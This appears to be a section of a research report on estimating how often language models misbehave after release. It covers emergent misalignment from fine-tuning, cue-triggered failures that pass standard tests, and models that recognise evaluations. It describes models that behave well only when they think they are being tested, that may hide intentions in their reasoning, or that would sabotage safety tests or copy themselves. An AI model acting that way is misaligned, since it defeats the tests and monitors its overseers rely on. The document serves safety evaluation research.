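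Later work suggests the tendency is already in the model before fine-tuning. The same paper identifies a pattern of internal activity, shared by four unrelated kinds of bad training data, that exists in the original model. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7 per cent to zero. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well it would behave on that question afterwards. Developers may therefore be able to forecast some of these effects, now that they know to look for them.

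Much of the research measures the effect as one overall rate of misbehaviour. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with almost the same overall rate could differ greatly in the kinds of misbehaviour they showed, so an estimate for one kind is a poor basis for estimating the others.

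An elicitation probability estimated by the methods above applies to only one version of a model. Fine-tuning can raise it for queries far from the new training data, so a developer who tests only the new skill may miss the change. Fine-tuning also makes the line fitted to the original model's scores and any importance-sampling estimate out of date, so the developer has to measure again on a wide range of queries. Replaying ordinary conversations would be a good way to do this if the misbehaviour appears in them fairly often.

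A rare failure may not appear in tests run before release. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies for misalignment, including mixing harmless examples into the training data and training the model afterwards on good answers. All three could make a model look safe in standard tests while it still misbehaved when the prompt contained a certain kind of cue. The paper also found that such cues can be hard to predict or list in advance.

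Suppose that one query in ten million contains such a cue and that the model then almost always misbehaves. A test with 1,000 random queries has a 1-in-10,000 chance of including the cue, so the fitted line will almost certainly be based only on queries without it. Importance sampling will correctly estimate a tiny risk for each of those queries. A replay of old conversations will include the cue only if earlier users wrote it. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the model would misbehave about 250 times daily.

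### Models that recognise tests

A language model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. They gave a separate copy of the model complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also checked how often the model's written reasoning mentioned being in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and how often it discussed oversight in general.

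| Source of the conversation | Labelled as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming, such as sabotage or deception | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public test of programming | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

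The labelling exercise is a form of two-sample test, like a classifier trained to tell old medical scans from new ones. Because the detector separates the tests from real conversations almost perfectly, the two must come from different distributions. Much of the difference is superficial, such as exam-style questions. A model that can spot a test when asked may not act on that knowledge, but automated monitors judged that thoughts about testing affected the model's decisions far more often in the alignment tests than in simulated deployments.

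If a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, the error in the estimated failure rate can be large. For example, a model might misbehave in one conversation in 1,000 when it believes the conversation is real, and never when it believes it is in a test. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in one test in 100,000 but in about one real conversation in 1,050. The test then understates the risk by a factor of 95. A test could also overstate the risk if the model treats an obviously artificial scenario as a game and misbehaves more freely.

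More queries or better statistics would not correct this. A line fitted to results from recognisable tests extrapolates the model's behaviour in tests, and importance sampling gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong quantity. Deployment simulation is much less exposed to this problem because its prompts come from real users. Its rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use on all three measures in the table.

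That protection depends on how realistic the simulation is, since small differences in the tools or software can reveal that it is a test. Two of the three measures also rely on the model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions, in which case rarely mentioning a test would no longer show that a model had failed to notice it.

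Real conversations are also of limited use for estimating the most serious failures. Few users of a chat service give the model a chance to sabotage a safety test or copy itself to another computer, so developers have to invent situations to find out whether it would. In the tests for scheming, which include such situations, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test about 1,500 times as often as in real use.
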